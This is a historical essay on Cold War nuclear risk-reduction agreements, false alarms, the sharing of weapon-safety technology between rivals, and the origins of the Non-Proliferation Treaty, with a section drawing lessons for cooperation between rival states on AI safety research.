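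The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) makes each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory, for keeping the link running continuously and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. It doesn't oblige either leader to send anything or to tell the truth.

David Kahn's book *The Codebreakers*, as quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, describes the hotline as a teleprinter link that ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Sending text, rather than speaking over the red telephone later shown in films, gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. The machines encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that was used only once, so neither side had to reveal how it protected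 its other secrets.

*Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), records the American view that the governments should generally reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Some Americans opposed even this, on grounds that fit the deterrence model. In their 1964 platform, Republicans complained that the administration had opened a hotline with a sworn enemy before one with a proven friend, and likened the government's general course to Munich.

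The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson to urge an end to the fighting. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that technicians had to connect it to the White House. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going only to investigate. A Soviet commander who saw carrier planes flying towards the war might easily have concluded that the United States was joining it.

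On 10 June Kosygin used the same link to threaten action, including military action, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline, which had earlier helped to explain a movement of American forces, thus contributed to a new one. Leaders can use a fast, direct channel to send threats as well as reassurances, and the hotline's makers could hardly have prevented this.

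The two governments agreed to modernise the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a copy of the treaty with a short history. The 1971 agreement added satellite circuits. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept the original circuits in service until the satellites worked and both sides agreed to drop them. The 1984 agreement added facsimile machines, which could send maps.

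### What each article of the 1971 agreement requires

The hotline let leaders talk when they chose to, while the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971, required them to do so in specified situations. According to the State Department history printed with the text in *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the reason for the agreement was that even elaborate precautions could not rule out a technical fault, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorised act. The main obligations are in the first five articles.

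- **Article 1, safeguards at home.** Each state maintains and improves its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". It might fit locks to them, for example, but the rival has no right to check.
- **Article 2, accidents.** Each state must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state that owns the weapon must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
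- **Article 3, unidentified objects.** Each must immediately notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. This too applies only if the event could create a risk of war between them.
- **Article 4, missile launches.** Each must give advance notice of a planned launch if the missile will leave its territory in the direction of the other.
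- **Article 5, conduct during an incident.** In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act so as to make misinterpretation less likely. It may inform the other or ask it for information.

Article 6 of the 1971 agreement makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The remaining articles provide for consultations, give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature.

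These terms leave large gaps. The state that had the accident decides whether it could have created a risk of war, and the agreement sets up no inspectors or tribunal to question that judgement. Article 4 required no notice of the many test missiles the Soviet Union fired at Kamchatka, on its own Pacific coast. Article 3 does not clearly cover an alarm caused by a fault in a state's own computers, because there is no object to identify and no interference. Article 5 might cover it, but it makes the exchange of information optional. Such faults later caused the best-known American false alarms.

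### Why the two sides could agree on accidents before weapons

The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced no limits on weapons until May 1972. The Soviet Union wanted a separate deal on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The United States insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, because it feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy its own in their silos.

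Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told President Nixon in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970) that there might be some truth in the Soviet claim to be uncertain about American intentions. He added that the Americans were just as uncertain about Soviet intentions. His Soviet counterpart was Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister.

A quarrel in the spring of 1970 showed how this uncertainty could cause an accident. On 27 April, Semenov remarked that missile silos might be empty by the time they were attacked, because early warning would have allowed the missiles to be launched. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert 1973), a paper for the American arms control agency, reports that on 12 May Smith asked whether the Soviet Union meant that a government should fire its missiles on the strength of "possibly fallible" signals alone.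 He added that the United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack partly so that it would never have to launch on such signals.

The Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov privately resented the question and told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer. He said Soviet forces had been applying doctrine from American manuals. The American delegation concluded that Moscow might wrongly believe the United States had a policy of launching on warning. It saw some deterrent value in leaving the Soviet government unsure, but also danger, and recommended correcting the mistake. On 19 May Smith read out the Secretary of Defense's statement that launching on warning was a very dangerous strategy and that the United States should not adopt it. He invited the Soviets to make a similar statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later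 called the matter closed.

The exchange probably made a misunderstanding less likely, but only the Americans had given an assurance, and it concerned a policy they could change. Washington also limited its cooperation carefully. Before Smith spoke on 12 May, his superiors had the draft revised so that it did not imply joint systems for dealing with an accidental launch.

In July Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed the talks with Dobrynin. He said that a limit on ABMs alone would leave American missiles exposed to a Soviet first strike, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. When Dobrynin said Kissinger knew the Soviet Union didn't intend one, Kissinger answered that he "knew no such thing" and that the important thing was what reasonable people could deduce from the weapons. Yet in the same conversation he said he did not expect technical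 arrangements for notifying each other of accidents to present any undue problem.

He could hold both views because a false warning of accident would have gained the Soviet Union very little, while the United States might have lost its land-based missiles under an agreement on ABMs alone. The accident measures did not change either arsenal, and each government kept control of its own safeguards. Two working groups handled the measures alongside the main talks and had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971. A Soviet participant interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, remembered the accidents agreement as the first of the talks, reached while the delegations were still working on limits on defensive and offensive weapons.

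The White House had a motive beyond preventing accidents. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon's administration used the talks to give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations, which it hoped would discourage them from adventures elsewhere. A modest early agreement served that purpose, and would have done so even if nobody had expected a serious accident.

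### The Soviet proposal for action against a third country

The accident talks nearly expanded well beyond accidents. On 30 April 1970 Smith reported that Semenov wanted measures, some of them joint, against accidental and unauthorised launches, and also measures against war through "provocative attack by a third party". In such an attack, a country might fire at one superpower in the hope that it would blame and strike the other. Semenov's only concrete example of a safeguard was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which would have restricted weapons as well as guarding against accidents.

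In July, Semenov handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert in Vienna. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest a superpower alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. In his memoir *White House Years*, Kissinger described it as a proposal for joint action against the offender, with China as the obvious target.

The Americans had several reasons for that reading. Britain and France, the other nuclear powers, were American allies, while Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969. That summer a Soviet diplomat had asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union had also suggested that the superpowers might keep ABMs for defence against third countries. When Kissinger reported this suggestion in June 1970, Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote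 "very significant! China" beside it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The U.S. State Department's *Index* to the published records reflects the same reading, listing provocative attacks among the entries for China.

A joint response might have helped discourage a provocateur. But it would also have committed the United States to the Soviet side in a quarrel over who had provoked whom, and Kissinger thought it would give Moscow a free hand against Beijing. Nixon was then looking for an opening to China, which Kissinger visited secretly in July 1971. Early in a July 1970 meeting, Dobrynin told Kissinger that the clause need not hold up an agreement, but also that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for his government. When Kissinger later told him that something so politically important did not belong in SALT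 and should go to a higher level, Dobrynin avoided the point and offered to discuss the Middle East instead.

The final text contains no promise of joint action. Article 3 requires notification of unidentified objects whoever launched them, so a missile from a third country could still trigger that duty. The preamble says the agreement is in no way contrary to the interests of any other country. The superpowers agreed to tell each other about a shared danger but not to act together against its source, because one saw that source as an enemy and the other saw it as a possible partner.

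### What the later agreements added

Some of the better evidence that rules of this kind can change behaviour comes from navies. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required crews to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a quiet success and found that serious incidents had become less common.

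Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of that improvement, but the annual meetings continued after relations soured. The naval rules were also easier to enforce than the accident measures. A captain could see within minutes whether the other ship was obeying the rules and could respond in kind the next day, so both sides had a reason to keep to them. A government has no comparable way to detect an accident that its rival has kept quiet about.

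The governments returned to the 1971 agreement several times. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that they signed a common understanding related to it in June 1985, during a session of the commission that reviewed the arms treaties. In September 1987 they agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange notices. The text of that agreement, circulated by the United Nations, reaffirms their obligations under the 1971 agreement and the agreement on incidents at sea.

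In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union closed the gap left by article 4 of the 1971 agreement. The new text, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), reaffirms that agreement and requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it is going. The risk reduction centres carried these notices and, later, the routine reports required by arms control treaties. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1987), a State Department page on the centres, the American centre also ran links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. By then the centres' staff were exchanging notices routinely, whereas the hotline had been reserved for crises.

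### False alarms that the measures did not prevent

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from an exercise into the live system. Within minutes, officers established that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. After the American press reported the incident, Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials found the letter offensive and drafted a cold reply. They treated a reasonable complaint about a common danger largely as an attempt to score a point.

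In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Again, officers compared the reports with the sensors and found no attack. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He could not be sure, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before. The Soviet government kept the episode secret, and it became public only in the 1990s.

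In these cases, officers relied on a second set of sensors or their own judgement, and no message from the rival ended the alarm. A call to Moscow in 1979 could only have brought a denial, which an attacker would also have given. The agreements were better suited to alarms caused by a real launch, where the other side knew something useful in advance.

Norwegian and American scientists caused an alarm of this kind on 25 January 1995, when they launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of the Russian early-warning radars. On their screens the rocket resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket fell into the sea near Svalbard, as planned.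 Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating, but relations at the time were good enough to make an attack implausible.

Norway was not a party to the 1971 agreement, but it had given the advance notice that article 4 would have required of a party. The failure was inside the Russian bureaucracy. Agreements between governments get a notice only as far as the foreign ministry or the command centre, and the person who has a few minutes to interpret a radar screen may be several offices away.

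Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) explains why such failures are hard to eliminate. Sagan, a political scientist, studied accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces and argued that the organisations in charge often hide their mistakes from outsiders and their own superiors. An officer who reports an error may be blamed for it, the service may fear for its budget or reputation, and secrecy rules make concealment easy. The same kind of error can then happen again.

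One of his cases comes from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, test data again produced a false warning of an attack at NORAD.

Sagan's argument is a strong objection to article 2, because a government cannot warn its rival of an accident that its own forces have concealed from it. The duty to notify may even make concealment more tempting, since a report could lead to an admission to the enemy. Petrov's case fits this pattern. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm, and the flaw he had exposed embarrassed those responsible for the satellites. Any incident channel between rivals would have the same weakness,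 because it works best for planned events that embarrass nobody.

Governments do sometimes report embarrassing accidents. When fire broke out aboard the Soviet missile submarine K-219 near Bermuda in October 1986, Gorbachev promptly told President Reagan that the fire posed no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. Six months earlier, his government had said nothing about the Chernobyl reactor disaster for two days. It may have learned from the criticism of that silence, and Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan at a summit in Reykjavik. But the submarine was also burning on the surface within easy reach of American aircraft, so the Soviets could have hidden little by staying silent.

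### Did the measures reassure?

Sceptics can point out that the agreements required almost no sacrifice. A state that planned to attack would have signed them too, so by Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, a signature was weak evidence of a state's intentions. Both arsenals continued to grow after 1971. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces to deter the Soviet Union from intervening in another Middle East war. The measures also did not relieve the fear that Schelling described. In 1981, eighteen years after the hotline opened, the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

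The hotline and the Accidents Measures Agreement could reassure a rival about a particular event. For Johnson's message about the *Liberty* to work, Kosygin had to believe only that certain planes were not about to join a war, not that the United States was peaceful. Even an expansionist government would normally send an honest message of this kind, because it gains nothing from an accidental war. But a message is least credible when the receiver most suspects an attack, so the hotline could not replace missiles able to survive one.

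The measures required little sacrifice, which also made them acceptable to both sides. In a 1960 essay reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling argued that precautions against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy, and that a country could improve its military position by working with its enemies. He hoped the armed services might come to support such schemes. The notices largely met this standard, since the officers who exchanged them gave up no weapons or plans.

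More ambitious cooperation has been less successful. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data. It would have helped with alarms like the one in 1995, because Russian crews could have checked their radar readings against American satellite data. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the centre, and it never opened.

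The simple notices have lasted much longer. When Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear arms in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning did not protect the people of Dnipro, but it gave American officers watching the launch less reason to mistake it for an attack on NATO.

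## Why would a state help its rival make dangerous technology safer?

When a state gives its rival advance notice of a missile launch, it does not make the rival's own weapons safer. The 1971 agreement left each government responsible for safeguarding its own weapons. A state with better methods could also teach them to its rival. The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons to be secure, since a missile that a Soviet officer launched without orders would have killed Americans.

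Helping a rival make its weapons safer may reveal how the helper's own weapons work, and a rival that trusts its weapons more may keep more of them ready to fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident in the rival's forces would do the helper 100 units of harm, and that help would cut the yearly probability of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent. Help would then prevent an expected 1 unit of harm a year, more than the 0.5 units it would cause by exposing secrets and making the rival more confident. But if the rival responds by putting more weapons on alert, so that the probability falls only to 1.6 per cent, help would prevent only 0.4 units, and the helper would do better to withhold it.

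### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, largely because it kept many weapons in Europe on allied aircraft and missiles, with only a few American soldiers guarding them. Senior commanders held the codes, so a rogue crew, an ally or a thief who seized a weapon could not use it.

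The first permissive action links (PALs) were fairly simple electromechanical devices, and an engineer could understand the principle from a description. Later ones disable the weapon after several wrong codes and sit deep inside the warhead, where they are hard to bypass. Designing these later locks requires knowing a good deal about the warhead.

PALs do not protect against fires or plane crashes. To guard against those accidents, designers try to make a weapon "one-point safe", so that it produces no significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point. They may also use explosives that are hard to set off by accident. These features are part of the warhead's design, which makes them even harder to discuss with a rival than PALs.

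### What the United States shared and withheld

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in which the United States could have shared nuclear safety and security technology.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
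| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Sharing the basic technology required little contact. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described PALs in a public speech, which Soviet officials could read. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons.

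Complex methods also depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Experts have to work together to pass it on, and they need enough trust and experience of each other to do so without giving away secrets. Ding argues that this makes complex technology much harder to share. Rivals usually avoid the close technical cooperation that would build that trust.

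Earlier explanations emphasise that helping an enemy with its nuclear weapons invites political attack at home and may spread knowledge useful for building weapons. Neither explanation fits the four cases well by itself. McNaughton gave his speech less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when helping Moscow can hardly have been popular, while the Clinton administration withheld complex technology from China at a time when it wanted closer relations. Russia in the 1990s was not obviously a lower proliferation risk than China, since it had poorly guarded nuclear material and underemployed weapons scientists.

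Russia did have unusually close contact with American weapons scientists. The two countries' laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992 and worked together on basic science as well as security. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had also made the danger much more urgent, and that urgency might have overcome American caution even without Ding's mechanism.

A recipient's suspicion can also block a transfer that the helper is willing to make. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The money went to training and equipment such as fences and night-vision goggles, but the United States had not shared PALs. American officials worried about whether sharing them was legal, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

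### How American and Chinese weapons scientists lost contact

China wanted PALs long before the period Ding studies. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s and returned with a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on helping states make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty defines China as an existing one. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

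Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its cooperation with China, so he has inside knowledge but also a reason to defend the programme. In 1994 he and his colleagues concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling. Its warheads were apparently not one-point safe. They also suspected that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal had kept nothing from China and had deprived the United States of a chance to learn about Chinese controls.

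Hecker proposed cooperation on subjects including basic science, nuclear materials and weapons safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding materials, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. The Americans lost the close ties they had begun to form with Chinese weapons scientists, but hoped that success on the permitted subjects would eventually build enough trust to discuss weapons safety. In June 1998 the two countries held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of systems for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

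The programme ended the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Another panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it said that contacts between laboratories might be valuable for safety. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years.

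When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not the claim that the United States had benefited. The Cox Report had personally embarrassed Qian and his colleagues by leading many Chinese people to believe that their achievements were stolen.

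This history supports Ding's claim that help with complex safety technology depends on contact between experts. It also makes his explanation harder to separate from the political one, because politics kept restricting that contact and finally ended it. A government that expects criticism for cooperating with a rival may forbid the early, harmless exchanges that later ones require.

Both sides had reason to be suspicious. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had links to American intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew this. A visitor who can see whether a rival's weapons are safe will usually learn other things about them too.

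Cooperation continued at civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Hecker believes China's weapons sites benefited indirectly, through Chinese civilian experts, but after 1999 the Americans had no direct way to check.

University researchers found another way to cooperate, which avoided transferring sensitive technology. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford programme that brought together American and Chinese experts from 2014 until the Covid pandemic interrupted it in 2020. The experts worked out how terrorists might obtain or use radioactive material and what a security system would need to do to stop them. They left the design of equipment to each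 country, since China could by then build whatever it considered necessary. This method suits a capable rival but would have been less useful to China in 1994, when it lacked some of the equipment and experience.

By 2026 even civilian cooperation between the governments had largely stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, blamed strategic competition for derailing official engagement on nuclear security. On 28 and 29 July, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts to the jointly founded training centre. According to NTI (2026), the experts discussed uses of AI in nuclear security, new kinds of reactor and rules against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Such meetings keep experts in touch, but the participants cannot commit their governments.

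### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

AI researchers in rival states start with more contact than nuclear weapons designers had. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Much of this research is also public. Cooperation is harder when companies or governments keep their methods secret, or when joint work would give one side access to the other's systems.

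Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of such work. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Why sharing may be acceptable | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and computing power | It can confirm what a state has declared without improving its AI | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, or a rival could build in a way to cheat |
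| Protocols: common procedures and standards | They mostly set down what both sides already know | States could shape the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Some testing software reveals little | A rival could use it for other purposes or insert a hidden flaw |
| Evaluations: tests of what AI systems can do | Tests for false or biased answers need few secrets | Tests for cyberattack or weapons skills could expose secrets or show a rival how to improve its system |

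They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against work on the latter two. Evaluations are awkward because a tester has to get a system's best possible performance to find out how dangerous it is, and a developer can use the same techniques to make its product better. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks.

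The researchers ranked the areas by their own judgement of risk and left the benefits of each area for others to study. An area could be safe to share partly because it contains little to help a rival prevent an accident. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, this is a particular problem for protocols. Two governments could agree that developers must test whether their systems resist shutdown, but the written rule would not give a less experienced laboratory the skill to run the test well.

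RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats PALs as a precedent for making a competitor safer to protect oneself. But it suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and focus on subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. It also argues for contact now, because later cooperation may depend on it. These two recommendations conflict somewhat, because experts who discuss only reporting rules will not learn to work together on anything more sensitive.

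### Do states use safer technology more boldly?

Even help that gives away no secrets can lose some of its safety benefit, because people use a safer technology more boldly. A country without reliable locks on its warheads might store them apart from its missiles, which slows any launch, including an unauthorised one. With good locks, it could keep the warheads on the missiles and respond faster in a crisis, but its rivals would then have less time to discover a false alarm.

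The rival would have to put many more weapons on alert to cancel the safety benefit completely. If help reduced the accident risk from each weapon on alert by 80 per cent, the rival would have to put five times as many on alert before the total risk returned to its old level. But the helping state might object well before that point, because weapons on alert can also be used on purpose.

American experience with PALs suggests that the effect is real. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed at how loosely the United States controlled its weapons there. PALs eased much of that concern, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept rising, to a peak of about 7,300 in 1971. The build-up had military causes too, so it is impossible to say how many fewer weapons there would have been without the locks.

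Chinese nuclear testing shows how closely safety and military improvement can be connected. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, and China demonstrated a safer explosive in its last test, in July 1996. But according to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, a test during the delegation's visit also established principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China's recent build-up, to perhaps 600 warheads, is not good evidence that American help had an offsetting effect, because that help concerned the security of materials and the contact between weapons laboratories had ended long before.

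Road safety provides better data, though on a very different kind of decision. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which cancelled the benefit of safety regulations. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. But a state in a race has a stronger reason than a driver to turn extra safety into speed, because its rival gains when it slows down. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a small improvement in safety could be enough to make both sides deploy.

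A government that doubts it can control an AI system has a reason to keep that system away from weapons and power grids. A rival that helped solve the control problem would remove that reason. Nobody has measured how strongly governments would respond, but one safety technique has already made AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models less likely to produce harmful output and better at following instructions. Companies adopted it widely because it made chatbots easier to sell.

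## How did the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union shared little information about the safety of their own warheads, but they cooperated much more to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The main result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most of the world's states eventually promised not to build or receive them. The two governments reached the treaty slowly, and neither had at first opposed every new nuclear state. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample atomic bomb before their alliance broke down in 1959, and the United States was planning to give its European allies a share in a nuclear force.

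### Kennedy's approach to Moscow about China

In January 1963 President Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a treaty banning nuclear tests was to halt or delay China's development of a nuclear bomb. Soon afterwards his adviser Averell Harriman wrote to him that Washington and Moscow could together force China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified American documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less confident. They reported in April that overt military action by the United States alone would be unrealistic, since China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation would greatly improve the odds but doubted that Moscow would offer it.

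McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in May. Dobrynin refused to discuss China and complained instead about the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control that would include West Germany. Kennedy wondered at a cabinet meeting whether he could give up the MLF as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

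In July Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev did not commit to either. He said that he could not isolate China while France also rejected the test ban, and that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. He also had political reasons to avoid the subject, since a Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow and he could hardly discuss attacking another communist state with the Americans.

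William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said in 1964 that Kennedy had mused about an anonymous aircraft destroying the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) treats Foster's recollection as further evidence that senior officials were interested in arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. Bundy later dismissed such discussions as just talk, and historians still disagree about what Kennedy intended. But American officials kept planning after Khrushchev's refusal. They agreed with Taiwan to study commando raids, although Kennedy doubted that several hundred men could fly to such distant sites without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air attacks.

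The two governments also disagreed sharply about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. His reasoning was much closer to Khrushchev's than to Kennedy's. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the Soviet Union had still shown no interest in joint action, and President Johnson had decided not to act alone.

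### Germany and the bargain of 1966

Moscow was much more worried about West Germany. American officials saw the MLF as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, and Bundy told Dobrynin that it would restrain German nationalism by binding the country more closely to NATO. Soviet leaders, whose country Germany had invaded in 1941, saw it as a step towards German control over nuclear weapons. The security dilemma applied to nonproliferation itself, because a measure the Americans meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons looked to the Soviets like a way of spreading them.

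At the end of 1964, President Johnson stopped pressing his allies to accept the MLF, but he did not formally abandon it. The draft treaty that the United States proposed in 1965 left room for a joint NATO force, while the Soviet draft would have ruled one out and might also have barred West Germany from NATO's nuclear planning. In the autumn of 1966, Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, found wording that both could accept. It said that a nuclear state would not transfer its weapons, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever, which ruled out transfers to an alliance. The text did not mention consultation among allies or American weapons that stayed under American control on allied soil, and Washington took this to mean that both could continue.

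| | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A jointly owned NATO force and the option of arming its allies | Its weapons in Europe and nuclear planning with its allies |
| Soviet Union | Its effort to exclude West Germany from NATO's nuclear planning, and the option of arming its own allies | A German promise, under treaty, not to acquire the bomb |

Neither superpower gave up any nuclear weapons of its own, but both agreed not to give them to allies. This was probably easy for the Soviet Union after its experience with China. It was harder for the United States, because West Germany had to renounce the bomb in a treaty that its protector had negotiated with its main enemy.

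The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defined nuclear states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Its other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no date for disarmament and did not require the nuclear states to accept inspections. West Germany signed in November 1969, but France and China did not join until 1992.

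### The Soviet approach to Washington about China

By 1969 the superpowers had reversed their earlier roles on China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb two years before. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border that March, Moscow, rather than Washington, raised the idea of attacking the Chinese nuclear sites. Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official, asked William Stearman of the State Department about such an attack over lunch in Washington on 18 August, and Stearman answered that the United States would be very concerned. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the Sino-Soviet quarrel became a massive breach of the peace.

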